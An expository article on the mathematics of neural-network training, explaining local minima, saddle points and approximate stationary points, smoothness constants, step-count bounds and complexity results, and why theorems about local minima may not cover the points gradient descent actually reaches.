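# Local minima and approximate stationary points: what a guarantee about neural-network training has to cover, and what smoothness it assumes

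## What training is proved to reach

A neural network computes its output from an input and a vector w of d adjustable numbers, called weights. The loss f(w) measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on the training data. Training starts from some w, usually a random one, and changes it step by step to make f(w) smaller.

Some theorems about training concern the landscape of f, the surface whose height over each w is the loss there. A typical result is that every local minimum, meaning the bottom of any dip however shallow, has some good property, such as a loss no worse than a simpler model's. Other theorems establish that the training algorithm reaches a certain kind of point after a given number of steps. A guarantee about the trained network needs both kinds of theorem, and they must concern the same points, which they often don't.

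The basic algorithm is gradient descent, which Augustin-Louis Cauchy proposed in 1847. The gradient ∇f(w) is the vector of the loss's d first derivatives. It points in the direction f rises fastest, and its length is the slope in that direction. Gradient descent moves the opposite way, from w to w − η∇f(w), where the step size η is a small positive number. Computing the exact gradient requires a pass through all the training data, so practitioners mostly use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient at each step from a few randomly drawn examples. The estimate is noisy but correct on average.

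Classifying a point requires the curvature of f as well as its slope. The curvature is given by the Hessian, the d × d matrix of second derivatives. Its eigenvectors are d perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the curvature of f along the corresponding direction. An eigenvalue is positive where the surface bends upwards, as in a valley, and negative where it bends downwards, as over a ridge. The smallest eigenvalue, λmin, matters most in what follows.

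### Minima, saddles and near misses

A local minimum is a point where the loss is no higher than at any other point in some neighbourhood around it. A stationary point is one where the gradient is exactly zero. It can be a local minimum, a local maximum, or a saddle point, which is neither.

In the lecture notes *Optimization*, Sutherland (2024) uses a network small enough to work through by hand to show that a stationary point need not be a local minimum. The network multiplies its input by two weights, v and w. Its only training example has input 1 and target 1, so the squared loss is (vw − 1)², which is zero along the curve vw = 1. Both derivatives also vanish at the origin, but the loss there is 1 and the Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and −2. The origin is a saddle, because the loss falls if v and w increase together from there and rises if they move in opposite directions. In *Stationary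 points, non-convex optimization, and more*, Kakade warns students that starting a network with every weight at zero often means starting on a saddle like this.

The origin in this example is a strict saddle because the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, so second derivatives are enough to reveal a direction in which the loss falls. A non-strict saddle is also not a local minimum, but its Hessian has no negative eigenvalue, so second derivatives are not enough. The standard example is x³ at x = 0, where the slope and curvature are both zero but the function still falls to the left. Small networks have such points too. If Sutherland's example is given a third weight, the loss becomes (uvw − 1)². Every second derivative is then zero at the origin, but the loss still falls when all three weights increase together.

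A second-order stationary point has a zero gradient and a Hessian with no negative eigenvalues. Such a point need not be a local minimum: x³ meets both conditions at x = 0 but has no minimum there. Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues note in *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) that telling saddle points from local minima is NP-hard in general, even for smooth functions.

An algorithm that takes finitely many steps will rarely reach a gradient of exactly zero, so theorems about algorithms use a tolerance. An ε-stationary point is a point where the gradient has length at most ε. This definition admits many points that are not stationary. In the two-weight network, the gradient at v = w = 0.001 has length about 0.003, so the point is ε-stationary for ε = 0.01, although its loss is still 1 to within a few parts in a million. Kakade gives examples from larger networks. The gradient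 is zero when every ReLU unit (a unit that outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise) has switched off, and nearly zero when sigmoid units, whose response levels off at both ends, are far out on the flat parts.

### How fast slope and curvature may change

A gradient computed at w is a guide to the next step only if it stays roughly right over the length of that step. The smoothness constant L bounds how fast it can change:

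‖∇f(w) − ∇f(w′)‖ ≤ L‖w − w′‖ for all w and w′.

A loss f is L-smooth, or has an L-Lipschitz gradient, if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance between any two points. For f(w) = 5w², the slope is 10w, so L = 10. If the loss is twice differentiable, the condition means that every eigenvalue of its Hessian lies between −L and L everywhere.

The Hessian constant ρ limits how fast the Hessian changes, as L does for the gradient. Between two points at distance r, the Hessian changes by at most ρr. For f(w) = w³ the second derivative is 6w, so ρ = 6. A function can have a finite ρ without a finite L, and vice versa. The cubic has no finite L on the whole line, because its curvature grows without limit. The function that equals w² for positive w and zero elsewhere has L = 2 but no finite ρ, because its curvature jumps from 0 to 2 at the origin.

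Network losses don't have a finite L that holds over all possible weights. In the two-weight example, the second derivative with respect to v is 2w², which grows without bound as w grows. Sutherland finds the same in networks with one hidden layer, where the loss is smooth only if the weights are bounded. A local constant still exists around any particular w, and the argument below requires L only along the path that training takes. Losses with kinks, such as those of ReLU networks, have no L at a kink and require other tools.

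### The descent lemma

If the gradient is L-Lipschitz, f cannot rise above a certain parabola around each point:

f(w′) ≤ f(w) + ⟨∇f(w), w′ − w⟩ + (L/2)‖w′ − w‖².

The middle term is the change that the slope at w predicts. The last is the most that curvature can add to it. Now let w′ be the result of one gradient step with η = 1/L. The middle term becomes −‖∇f(w)‖²/L and the last becomes +‖∇f(w)‖²/(2L), which leaves

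f(w′) ≤ f(w) − ‖∇f(w)‖²/(2L).

This is the descent lemma. Each step lowers the loss by at least the squared gradient length over 2L.

The guaranteed decrease per step limits how many steps are needed to reach an ε-stationary point. Let Δ be the gap between the starting loss and the lowest value f can take. Each step from a point where the gradient's length exceeds ε lowers the loss by more than ε²/(2L), and the total decrease cannot exceed Δ. So at least one of the first 2LΔ/ε² iterates (the successive values of w) is ε-stationary. For example, if L = 10, Δ = 1 and ε = 0.01, each such step lowers the loss by more than 0.000005, so there must be fewer than 200,000 of them. Making ε ten times smaller raises this limit a hundredfold, to 20 million.

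The number of weights d does not appear in the count, which is a large part of its appeal for networks with billions of weights. The result concerns some iterate, not necessarily the last one. This is a mild defect, since one can record the gradient length at each step and keep the point where it was smallest.

Abbaszadehpeivasti, de Klerk and Zamani (2021), in *The exact worst-case convergence rate of the gradient method*, proved that with step size 1/L, the smallest squared gradient length so far is at most 4LΔ/(3N + 2) after N steps. They also built a function of one variable that attains this bound. For the numbers above, the bound gives about 133,000 steps instead of 200,000. Their function has the same slope at every point that gradient descent visits, and the slope dips to half that value in between. The minimum drop in the descent lemma occurs on a parabola, where a single step lands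 exactly at the bottom. To keep the slope from shrinking, the function has to fall by 1.5 times that minimum at each step, which accounts for the difference between the two counts. Jin and colleagues state the classical theorem with LΔ/ε² steps, omitting the factor of 2 that their own version of the lemma produces. That would give 100,000 steps here, which is too few for the worst-case function.

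The dependence on ε is a firmer limit than the constant. Hermant, Aujol and colleagues (2026) recall in *Continuized Nesterov Momentum Achieves the O(ε^(-7/4)) Complexity in Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* that no method using only gradients can improve on ε⁻² in the worst case when only the gradient is assumed to be Lipschitz. The faster rate in their title also requires a Lipschitz Hessian.

Noise in SGD's gradient estimates increases the classical bound on the number of steps. If the estimates have variance σ², the bound grows by a factor of about 1 + σ²/ε², so it scales as ε⁻⁴ for small ε. With σ = 1 in the running example, the bound is roughly a billion steps, before constants and logarithmic factors.

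Network losses are not convex, so a point with zero gradient need not be a global minimum, as it would be for a loss shaped like a single bowl. Without some further assumption, convergence to such a stationary point "is the best we may get in theory", according to the textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024). The point that gradient descent reaches could be a saddle or even a maximum, according to *Recent Theoretical Advances in Non-Convex Optimization* (2020), though a maximum is unlikely because plain gradient descent ends on one only if it starts exactly there. Kakade adds that in practice it is not obvious which kind of point one has reached.

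### Where the curvature threshold comes from

A stronger guarantee also requires that the loss curve downward at most slightly at the point training reaches. Such a point, called an approximate second-order stationary point, is an ε-stationary point where the Hessian's smallest eigenvalue is at least −√(ρε).

The square root comes from comparing two distances. Suppose the gradient has length ε and the surface bends downwards with strength γ in some direction. The bend affects the loss more than the slope does only beyond a distance of roughly ε/γ. But the Hessian may change by ρ per unit of distance, so the downward bend may be gone after a distance of γ/ρ. The bend is sure to last long enough to outweigh the slope only if ε/γ is smaller than γ/ρ, that is, if γ is larger than √(ρε). Weaker negative curvature need not lead to a meaningful drop in the loss.

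*Cubic regularization of Newton method and its global performance* (Nesterov and Polyak, 2006) derives the same pairing from an algorithm. Each step minimises a quadratic model of f plus a penalty proportional to the cube of the step's length. When the penalty is scaled to match ρ, a step of length r ends at a point where the gradient has length at most ρr² and the smallest eigenvalue is at least −(3/2)ρr. Setting ρr² = ε makes the second bound −(3/2)√(ρε). *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (Jin, Ge and colleagues, 2017) keeps this relation without the 3/2, and notes that other papers use two unrelated tolerances for the gradient and the curvature. Tying the tolerances together leaves a single number to report and makes the units agree, since √(ρε) has the units of a second derivative. However, if ε exceeds L²/ρ, the curvature threshold lies below −L, and every point of an L-smooth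 function satisfies the curvature condition.

For the two-weight network, with weights confined to within distance 2 of the origin, ρ is 12. With ε = 0.01, the threshold for the smallest eigenvalue is about −0.35. The point v = w = 0.001, where the loss is 1, passed the gradient test but fails the eigenvalue test because its smallest eigenvalue is close to −2.

### The chain of inclusions

For a twice-differentiable loss the exact classes nest, with the ε-stationary points outermost:

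local minima ⊆ second-order stationary points ⊆ stationary points ⊆ ε-stationary points

The first inclusion holds because no short step from a local minimum lowers the loss. If the gradient were nonzero, a short step against it would lower the loss, and if the Hessian had a negative eigenvalue, a short step along its eigenvector would too. The other two inclusions follow from the definitions. The examples show that each inclusion can be strict. The origin of x³ is a second-order stationary point but not a local minimum, the origin of the two-weight network is stationary but its Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, and v = w = 0.001 is ε-stationary but not stationary. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (2017) points out that if every saddle is strict, the second-order stationary points are exactly the local minima.

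Approximate second-order stationary points do not quite fit this ordering. They include all exact second-order stationary points, and they are all ε-stationary. They exclude any stationary point with strong downward curvature, but include saddles where that curvature is weak enough.

The descent lemma guarantees an approximate stationary point, which belongs to the largest of these classes, but many theorems about learning problems concern only the smallest class, local minima. Jin and colleagues list results of the form "all local minima are global minima" for matrix completion, phase retrieval, tensor decomposition and certain deep networks. The two-weight network also has this property, because its only local minima lie on the curve vw = 1, where the loss is zero. Yet the point v = w = 0.001 meets the step-count guarantee for ε = 0.01 even though almost all of the loss remains.

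If gradient descent from a random start converges, it almost surely converges to a second-order stationary point, but this result doesn't bound the number of steps. Adding small random perturbations gives a bound for reaching an approximate second-order stationary point, assuming that ρ, the Lipschitz constant of the Hessian, is finite.

Even then, a theorem about the loss landscape may not extend to the points training reaches. Shamir (2018), in *Are ResNets Provably Better than Linear Predictors?*, proved that in a simple residual network, where a block's output is added to its input, every local minimum has a loss no higher than the best linear predictor's. He also proved a version for points that are approximately second-order stationary in some of the weights. But its error term depends on the size of those weights and "can be arbitrarily bad if the norm is sufficiently large". Since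 nothing in the set-up stops the weights from growing during training, he could not conclude that gradient descent on this network does as well as a linear predictor.

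## Why a property of all approximate stationary points is a stronger demand

A guarantee about every approximate stationary point is harder to prove than one about every local minimum, because the proof has to cover a larger set of points, and each added point is a possible counterexample. The larger set makes an algorithm's task easier, since the algorithm only has to find one point in it. Gradient descent reaches approximate stationary points with little computation, while local minima can be very hard to find.

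### Finding and recognising local minima

One gradient computation is enough to check whether a point is ε-stationary, but recognising a local minimum can take far longer. Murty and Kabadi (1987), in *Some NP-complete problems in quadratic and nonlinear programming*, proved that checking whether a given point fails to be a local minimum is NP-complete, even for quadratic functions with simple constraints. NP-complete problems are the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check, and no algorithm solves one in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length) unless P = NP.

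A related construction without constraints shows where the difficulty comes from. Take a graph, and call a set of its vertices stable if no edge joins two of them. Give each vertex i a variable zᵢ, pick a number k, and let

f(z) = k Σ zᵢ⁴ + 2k Σ zᵢ²zⱼ² − (Σ zᵢ²)²,

where the middle sum runs over the edges and the other two over the vertices. Now set zᵢ = t on a stable set with s members and zᵢ = 0 elsewhere. The middle sum vanishes and f equals s(k − s)t⁴, which is negative whenever s exceeds k, however small t is. So if the graph has a stable set with more than k members, the origin is not a local minimum. Ahmadi and Zhang (2020), in *On the Complexity of Finding a Local Minimizer of a Quadratic Function*, include a proof of the converse: without such a set f is never negative, and the origin is a local minimum. With two unconnected vertices and k = 1.5, for instance, f falls as −t⁴ along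 z₁ = z₂ = t. An edge between them turns f into half of (z₁² + z₂²)², which has its minimum at the origin.

Deciding whether a graph has a large stable set is NP-hard, so recognising the minimum is NP-hard too. The gradient and Hessian at the origin don't help, because they are zero for every graph. Four is the lowest polynomial degree at which this hardness arises. Ahmadi and Zhang's *Complexity Aspects of Local Minima and Related Notions* (2020) gives a polynomial-time test for cubics.

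An algorithm might still find some local minimum that is easy to recognise. In 1992 Pardalos and Vavasis listed this as an open problem for quadratic functions over a polytope (a bounded region with flat sides). Ahmadi and Zhang showed that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a local minimum in this setting, or even a point within distance cⁿ of one, where n is the number of variables and c is any constant. They again encode a graph, this time in a very large polytope. If the graph has no large stable set, the only local minimum is the origin. Otherwise every local minimum lies on a face at least 3cⁿ from the origin, so finding a point within cⁿ of a local minimum would settle whether the graph has a large stable set.

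Network losses can be as hard to test. Ye (2026), in *Parameterized Complexity of Stationarity Testing for Piecewise-Affine Functions and Shallow CNN Losses*, constructed training losses for shallow convolutional ReLU networks on which testing whether a given point is a local minimum is hard even when the network has few weights. The running time has to grow like the input size raised to a power proportional to the number of weights, assuming that no algorithm finds cliques (sets of mutually connected vertices) much faster than the known ones. Ye notes that this assumption still stands after the 2026 refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, a stronger assumption on which many such results rested. All these results are worst-case, and a loss with more structure can be much easier to test.

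The descent lemma's bound of 2LΔ/ε² steps to an ε-stationary point is modest for ε = 0.01 but not for ε = 10⁻⁵⁰. Hollender and Zampetakis (2023) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Non-Convex Optimization* that finding such a point with two or more weights is complete for PLS, a class of problems that can be solved by repeated small improvements, though possibly after a very long time. So no algorithm can find one in time polynomial in the number of digits of ε unless every problem in PLS has a polynomial-time algorithm. With a single weight, about log(1/ε) evaluations are enough.

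Kontogiannis, Panageas and Pollatos (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Avoiding Strict Saddle Points in Constrained Optimization*, report that without constraints, the problem is still PLS-complete when approximate second-order stationarity is also required. Constraints can make the problem harder. Under one strict definition, even checking a candidate is coNP-hard when the number of variables can grow, so again no polynomial-time test exists unless P = NP.

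### Three losses on which the larger set fails

A theorem about local minima can fail for the larger set in several ways, as three small functions show.

The function f(x, y) = x²/2 + y⁴/4 − y²/2 has gradient (x, y³ − y), so its stationary points are (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Its Hessian is diagonal with entries 1 and 3y² − 1. Both entries are positive at (0, 1) and (0, −1), so these points are local minima, and the loss at each is 1/4 − 1/2 = −1/4. At the origin the second entry is −1, so the origin is a saddle point, and the loss there is 0. Every local minimum therefore has loss −1/4, but not every stationary point does.

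The curvature test excludes all the ε-stationary points near the origin, because they have an eigenvalue close to −1. On the strip |y| ≤ 2, the third derivative 6y is at most 12 in absolute value, so ρ = 12 and the test's threshold for ε = 0.01 is about −0.35, as in the two-weight network. The remaining ε-stationary points lie within about 0.01 of a minimum, and their loss is within 0.0001 of −1/4.

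Gradient descent applies no such test. From any start with y = 0, it converges to the saddle. Kontogiannis and colleagues use the function (x² − 1)², which has minima at −1 and 1 and a local maximum at 0, to illustrate why this is difficult to avoid. A rule that always moves downhill has to step left from points just left of 0 and right from points just right of it. If the step varies continuously with x, it must be zero at 0, where the second derivative is −4. They also prove more generally that no efficiently computable continuous update rule can guarantee that all its approximate resting points are approximately second-order stationary, unless the complexity class PLS equals its subclass CLS. Random perturbations are one way around this.

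A second example, f(x) = x²/(1 + x²), has no saddle, and its only stationary point is the global minimum at 0. Its slope is 2x/(1 + x²)², so at x = 10 the slope is 20/10,201, or about 0.002, while the loss is 100/101, or about 0.99. On the whole line, L = 2 and ρ is just under 5, so the curvature threshold for ε = 0.01 is about −0.2. The second derivative at x = 10 is about −0.0006, which easily passes. A smaller ε only moves the high-loss points outwards, because the slope far from the origin is roughly 2/x³. For any positive ε, there are ε-stationary points with loss arbitrarily close to 1.

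Gradient descent eventually leaves this plateau. With step size 1/L, it gets from x = 10 to x = 1 in about 2,600 steps, and from x = 100 to x = 1 in about 25 million. But with ε = 0.01, x = 10 is already an approximate stationary point, so a run that starts there satisfies the guarantee before its first step.

On some losses it never gets back. Josz and Li (2023), in *Certifying the absence of spurious local minima at infinity*, studied a small matrix-completion problem, in which the task is to fill in a table of numbers from a few known entries. The table has two rows and two columns, the model for entry (i, j) is xᵢyⱼ, and three entries are known to be 1. The loss is

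f = (x₁y₁ − 1)² + (x₂y₁ − 1)² + (x₂y₂ − 1)².

Every local minimum of this loss is global and every saddle is strict, but when Josz and Li ran gradient descent ten times from random initial weights between −1 and 1, three runs got stuck.

The formula shows how that can happen. Suppose a run has reached a loss below 2 while x₂y₁ is negative. To reach zero loss, it would have to cross x₂ = 0 or y₁ = 0, where two of the three terms equal 1 and the loss is therefore at least 2. Small downhill steps cannot cross, but they can lower the loss by making some weights ever larger. At x₁ = t, x₂ = −1/t, y₁ = 1/t, y₂ = −t, the first and last terms vanish and the loss is (1 + 1/t²)², which falls towards 1 as t grows. The gradient's length there is about 2.8/t. Josz and Li call this a spurious local minimum at infinity, and point out that the gradient and the Hessian cannot detect one. A loss that grows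 without limit in every direction has none. Josz and Li also proved that deep linear networks (chains of weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them) have none under squared loss.

The third example is x³, where the curvature test itself is too weak because it accepts the point 0 although the function has no minimum. For ε = 0.01 and ρ = 6, every x between −0.041 and 0.058 is an approximate second-order stationary point. The test can fail in the same way on a loss that is bounded below. The function x⁴/4 + x³/3 equals 0 at x = 0, and its first and second derivatives are also zero there, but its minimum is −1/12, at x = −1.

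Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, found a much flatter saddle in tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs by multiplication along the branches of a tree. They proved that if such a network can represent its target exactly, every local minimum is global, provided that no smaller weights give the same output. One possible target is parity, which is whether an odd number of the n input bits are 1. With every weight set to 1/2, the network assigns 1/2 to both answers for every input. This point is a saddle, and moving a small distance r from it lowers the loss by at most a constant times r to the power n/2 + 1. The construction needs at least four inputs, so the power is at least 3, and the Hessian there cannot have a negative eigenvalue.

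Gradient descent cannot learn the class of parity functions in polynomially many steps, by a classical result of Kearns that Furman and colleagues apply to these networks. They propose saddles of this kind as the reason but do not prove it. They do show that a good theorem about local minima can hold for a family of targets that training cannot learn efficiently. Testing derivatives beyond the second does not solve the problem in general either, because finding a point that passes the fourth-order test can be NP-hard, a result they cite from Anandkumar and Ge.

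### When a small gradient means a nearby stationary point

The bad points for y⁴/4 − y²/2 and for x³ lie close to exact stationary points. The point x = 10 on the plateau does not, but restricting the weights to a bounded region removes such points if ε is small enough. Let K be a closed, bounded region on which the gradient is continuous, and choose a radius R. Let D be the part of K at distance R or more from every stationary point in K. D is also closed and bounded, so the gradient's length, which is continuous, attains a smallest value γ on D. This value is positive because D contains no stationary point. Every point of K with a gradient shorter than γ is therefore within R of an exact stationary point.

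The argument proves that γ exists but doesn't give its size. For x²/(1 + x²) on |x| ≤ 10, every point with slope below 0.0019 lies within 0.001 of the minimum. On |x| ≤ 100, the slope must be below about 0.000002 to guarantee that a point is near the minimum. The descent lemma's bound on the number of steps is about 1.1 million for the first tolerance and about a trillion for the second. Nobody can search the region to find γ in a network with millions of weights, and a guarantee that holds for "small enough ε" may apply only to tolerances that no training run reaches.

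A region with a small gradient may also contain no stationary point. The function x³ + 0.005x has slope 3x² + 0.005, which is never zero, yet x = 0 is ε-stationary for ε = 0.01 and has zero second derivative. This happens in deep networks too. In *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020) examined the numerical methods researchers had used to find stationary points of network losses. The methods often ended in, or passed through, places where the gradient's length had stopped changing without reaching zero. There, the Hessian has an eigenvalue near zero in the direction of the gradient. This casts some doubt on earlier empirical claims about the curvature at networks' stationary points, since some of those points may not have been stationary.

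Making the compactness argument quantitative requires assuming a value for γ. Dragomir, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A practical randomized trust-region method to escape saddle points in high dimension*, do so with two conditions. The (R, γ)-strong gradient property requires every point either to have a gradient of length at least γ or to lie within R of a stationary point. The μ-Morse property requires that no eigenvalue of the Hessian at any stationary point lies between −μ and μ. The plateau function satisfies the μ-Morse property with μ = 2, but on the whole line it fails the strong gradient property for every R and γ. The cubic x³ fails the μ-Morse property.

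Together with a finite ρ, the two conditions separate approximate stationary points near saddles from those near local minima. The Hessian changes by at most ρR over a distance R. So if R is at most μ/(2ρ), every point within R of a saddle has an eigenvalue of −μ/2 or lower, and every point within R of a local minimum has all its eigenvalues at μ/2 or higher. An approximate second-order stationary point with ε below both γ and μ²/(4ρ) has a small enough gradient that it must lie within R of some stationary point. That point cannot be a saddle, because the second-order condition requires every eigenvalue to be at least −√(ρε), which is above −μ/2. It is therefore a local minimum, and the loss there is lower by at most LR²/2, by the quadratic bound behind the descent lemma.

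A theorem that every local minimum has loss at most c thus implies that every approximate second-order stationary point has loss at most c + LR²/2. For x²/2 + y⁴/4 − y²/2 on the strip |y| ≤ 2, the constants are μ = 1, ρ = 12 and L = 11. With R = 1/24, the gradient norm is at least 0.04 outside the three discs around the stationary points. The argument works for any ε below 1/48, or about 0.02, and bounds the excess loss by 0.01. At ε = 0.01, the true excess is about two hundred times smaller than this bound.

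The constants can be far less favourable. Dragomir and colleagues give the example of approximating a symmetric matrix M with positive eigenvalues by a matrix of the form xxᵀ. Their two conditions hold there if the eigenvalues of M are distinct, but μ is the smallest gap between neighbouring eigenvalues, or the smallest eigenvalue if that is lower. If two eigenvalues are 1 and 1.001, μ is at most 0.001, and the limit μ²/(4ρ) on ε shrinks with the square of μ. The value of μ is also usually unknown. Dragomir and colleagues concede that their method therefore has no reliable stopping rule, because it cannot distinguish being near a saddle from being near a minimum when the gradient is small.

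### From one approximate point to a minimum nearby

One can also argue from measurements at a single point, without assuming anything about the rest of the landscape except a bound on ρ nearby. Suppose that at w the gradient has length at most ε and every eigenvalue of the Hessian is at least μ, where μ is now a measured positive number. A Lipschitz Hessian keeps f within ρr³/6 of its quadratic approximation at distance r. So at any point at distance r from w, the loss exceeds f(w) by at least

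−εr + μr²/2 − ρr³/6.

In the sum −εr + μr²/2 − ρr³/6, the first term is the most that the slope can subtract, the second is what the upward curvature adds, and the third allows for changes in the curvature. Dividing by r shows that the sum is positive exactly when ε < μr/2 − ρr²/6. The right-hand side is largest at r = 3μ/(2ρ), where it equals 3μ²/(4ρ) − 3μ²/(8ρ) = 3μ²/(8ρ).

If ε is below 3μ²/(8ρ), the loss is higher everywhere on the sphere of radius 3μ/(2ρ) around w than at w itself. The lowest point in the closed ball therefore lies inside it, not on its surface, and is a local minimum of f. Taking the smallest radius that works, instead of the one that allows the largest ε, shows that the minimum is within 4ε/μ of w.

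At the point (0.005, 0.998) of the double-well example, the gradient has length about 0.0064 and the smallest eigenvalue is 1. With ρ = 12, the limit on ε is about 0.031. For ε = 0.01, the argument shows that a minimum lies within 0.125 of the point, and the sharper estimate reduces this bound to 0.04. The actual distance is about 0.005.

The condition on the eigenvalues is much stronger than approximate second-order stationarity, which allows the smallest eigenvalue to be as low as −√(ρε). The argument doesn't cover points whose smallest eigenvalue lies between that value and μ. These include x = 0 on the cubic, but also the global minima of the two-weight network. The loss of that network is constant along the curve of minima vw = 1, so the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue at every one of them (at v = w = 1, the eigenvalues are 4 and 0). Neither the single-point argument nor the μ-Morse property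 covers this network, although all its local minima are global. Dragomir and colleagues expect that their requirement of isolated stationary points can be relaxed, but consider the extension non-trivial.

### What has to be added

A theorem about exact local minima needs none of the following. To extend it to the points that an algorithm is proved to reach, the arguments above use all four:

- A bounded region that training does not leave, or else a gradient that stays above some positive length far from the origin. Without one of these, plateaus and minima at infinity remain in the set. To name a tolerance in advance, one also needs a value for γ.
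- A finite smoothness constant L on that region. Besides entering the step count, it limits how much higher the loss can be at an ε-stationary point than at a stationary point nearby.
- A finite Hessian constant ρ. Besides entering the curvature test, it sets the distance over which an eigenvalue measured at one point remains informative.
- Strict saddles, with a known margin μ. A margin at the saddles alone is enough if the minima are well behaved in some other way, as in the robust strict-saddle property, which requires every point to have a large gradient, clearly negative curvature or a local minimum close by.

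## The case for guarantees about local minima

Researchers have tried to connect landscape theorems to training in three ways. Some prove a property of every local minimum and rely on a separate result that training ends at one. Others state the property for approximate second-order stationary points, which an algorithm can reach in a bounded number of steps. A third group tracks how the weights change from their random initialization, without analyzing the landscape. Many authors use more than one of these approaches, as Shamir did with his residual-network theorem.

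The attraction of working with local minima is that the theorems need few assumptions, and in particular no smoothness constants.

### Theorems without constants

Deep linear networks can compute only linear functions, but their loss is not convex in the weights. Baldi and Hornik conjectured in 1989 that under squared loss every local minimum is global. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved this for any depth and any layer widths, under conditions on the data that he regards as easy to satisfy in practice. With the inputs as the columns of X and the targets as the columns of Y, XXᵀ and XYᵀ must have full rank, the targets must have no more dimensions than the inputs, and YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹XYᵀ must have distinct eigenvalues. *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima* (2017) has a simpler proof, which matches each local minimum of the deep network to one of a shallow model.

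Laurent and von Brecht (2017), in *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss*, dropped the conditions on the data and allowed any differentiable convex loss, but required every hidden layer to be at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output layers. They also showed that differentiability is essential. Up to a constant, their counterexample is the convex loss |x| + max(1 − y, 0), where the network's two outputs are x = wa and y = wb. At w = 0, a = 1, b = 0 the loss is 1. Nearby it is 1 + |w||a| − wb, which is at least 1 when |b| < |a|, so the point is a local minimum. It is not a global minimum, because the loss is zero at w = b = 1 and a = 0.

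Soudry and Carmon (2016), in *No bad local minima*, studied a nonlinear network with a single output and one hidden layer of leaky ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and a fixed multiple of it otherwise. Using squared error as the loss, they proved that the training error is zero at every local minimum where the loss is differentiable, provided that the number of training examples is at most the input dimension times the number of hidden units. With 60,000 examples and 784 inputs, 77 hidden units are enough. The theorem holds for almost every dataset and almost every draw of a dropout-like noise that rescales each unit's output on each example. The exceptions have probability zero if the data and the rescaling factors both contain a little continuous noise.

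The proof is short enough to sketch. On example n the network's output is Σᵢ vᵢaᵢₙ(wᵢ·xₙ), where wᵢ and vᵢ are the weights into and out of hidden unit i, and aᵢₙ is the unit's slope on that example. Close to a differentiable point the slopes stay fixed. Let eₙ be the output minus the target, and for each unit let

gᵢ = (1/N) Σₙ eₙaᵢₙxₙ.

The derivative of the loss with respect to wᵢ is vᵢgᵢ. It is zero at a local minimum, so gᵢ = 0 for every unit with a nonzero vᵢ. If vᵢ is zero, the second derivatives with respect to wᵢ alone are zero, and the mixed ones with respect to vᵢ and wᵢ are the entries of gᵢ. A nonzero gᵢ would therefore give the Hessian a zero on its diagonal and a nonzero entry in the same row. A symmetric matrix with this pattern has a negative eigenvalue, but the Hessian at a local minimum has none, so gᵢ = 0 in this case as well. Soudry and Carmon reach the same equations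 by perturbing the weights. The conditions gᵢ = 0 form d₀d₁ linear equations in the N errors, and Soudry and Carmon prove that these almost always have rank N, whatever the weights. The only solution is then zero error on every example.

The argument uses only an exactly zero gradient, non-negative curvature and a rank, so it does not involve L, ρ or bounds on the weights. These quantities matter once the gradient is only known to have length at most ε. Suppose that every |vᵢ| is at least c, and let σ be the smallest factor by which the linear system can shrink a vector of errors. The loss is then at most Nε²/(2c²σ²). For N = 1,000, c = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 5/σ², which can be very large because "almost every dataset" ensures only that σ is positive. If some vᵢ are close to zero, the curvature step must be made quantitative as well.

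The result for deeper networks is weaker because it does not cover training all the layers together. Suppose N is at most the product of the widths of the last two hidden layers. If one perturbs all the weights slightly at random and then trains only the last two weight matrices, every differentiable local minimum of this restricted problem has zero loss.

Kawaguchi, Huang and Kaelbling (2019), in *Every Local Minimum Value Is the Global Minimum Value of Induced Model*, cover almost any architecture by giving up the claim that local minima are global. They assume that the loss is a differentiable convex function of the network's output, and that the output is a combination of its own partial derivatives with respect to the weights. Any network with a linear last layer meets the second condition, because its output equals the sum of each last-layer weight times the output's derivative with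 respect to that weight.

Their first theorem compares the network at a differentiable stationary point with a linear model whose features are the network's partial derivatives at that point. No choice of coefficients gives this linear model a lower loss than the network has. Some choice of coefficients reproduces the network's output. Changing one of these coefficients changes the loss at the same rate as changing the corresponding weight, which is zero at a stationary point. Since the linear model's loss is convex in its coefficients, these coefficients minimize it globally. If the gradient has length ε instead, convexity implies that any other coefficients lower the loss by at most ε times their distance from these. The theorem therefore extends to approximate stationary points without any smoothness constant, but the error bound grows with the size of the weights and of the coefficients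 they are compared with.

The theorem's strength depends on the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights. At the origin of the two-weight network, where the loss is (vw − 1)², both derivatives are zero. The comparison model can then only predict zero, so the guarantee holds trivially. For local minima, Kawaguchi and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee by adding to the comparison model the derivatives at nearby weights that give the same outputs. Moving from the origin to a small nonzero v with w = 0 leaves the output at zero but makes its derivative with respect to w nonzero. The enlarged model can then fit the target exactly, but the network at the origin does not, so the origin cannot be a local minimum.

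Researchers were optimistic about local minima before these proofs existed. In 2014 Dauphin and colleagues compared network losses to random functions of many variables, for which a stationary point far above the global minimum is unlikely to be a local minimum. At a local minimum, all d eigenvalues of the Hessian must be non-negative. If each sign were a coin toss, this would happen with probability 2⁻ᵈ, and nearly all high-loss stationary points would be saddles. A year later Choromanska and colleagues mapped a ReLU network to a spin glass, a model of disordered magnets, in which the number of local minima falls off exponentially above a certain loss.

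Soudry and Carmon object that the analogy with random functions is only qualitative and that the spin-glass mapping needs implausible assumptions. Kawaguchi counts seven of these assumptions and notes that under all seven, the targets no longer appear in the loss. He needs only parts of two, which together say that each path through the network is switched on at random with the same probability, independently of the inputs and the weights. The expected output of a ReLU network is then that of a deep linear one, so his theorem for deep linear networks carries over. But a network whose units switch on regardless of their input is a poor model of a network that has learned something, and he concedes that the theory does not yet apply directly to practice.

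### Whether training ends at a local minimum

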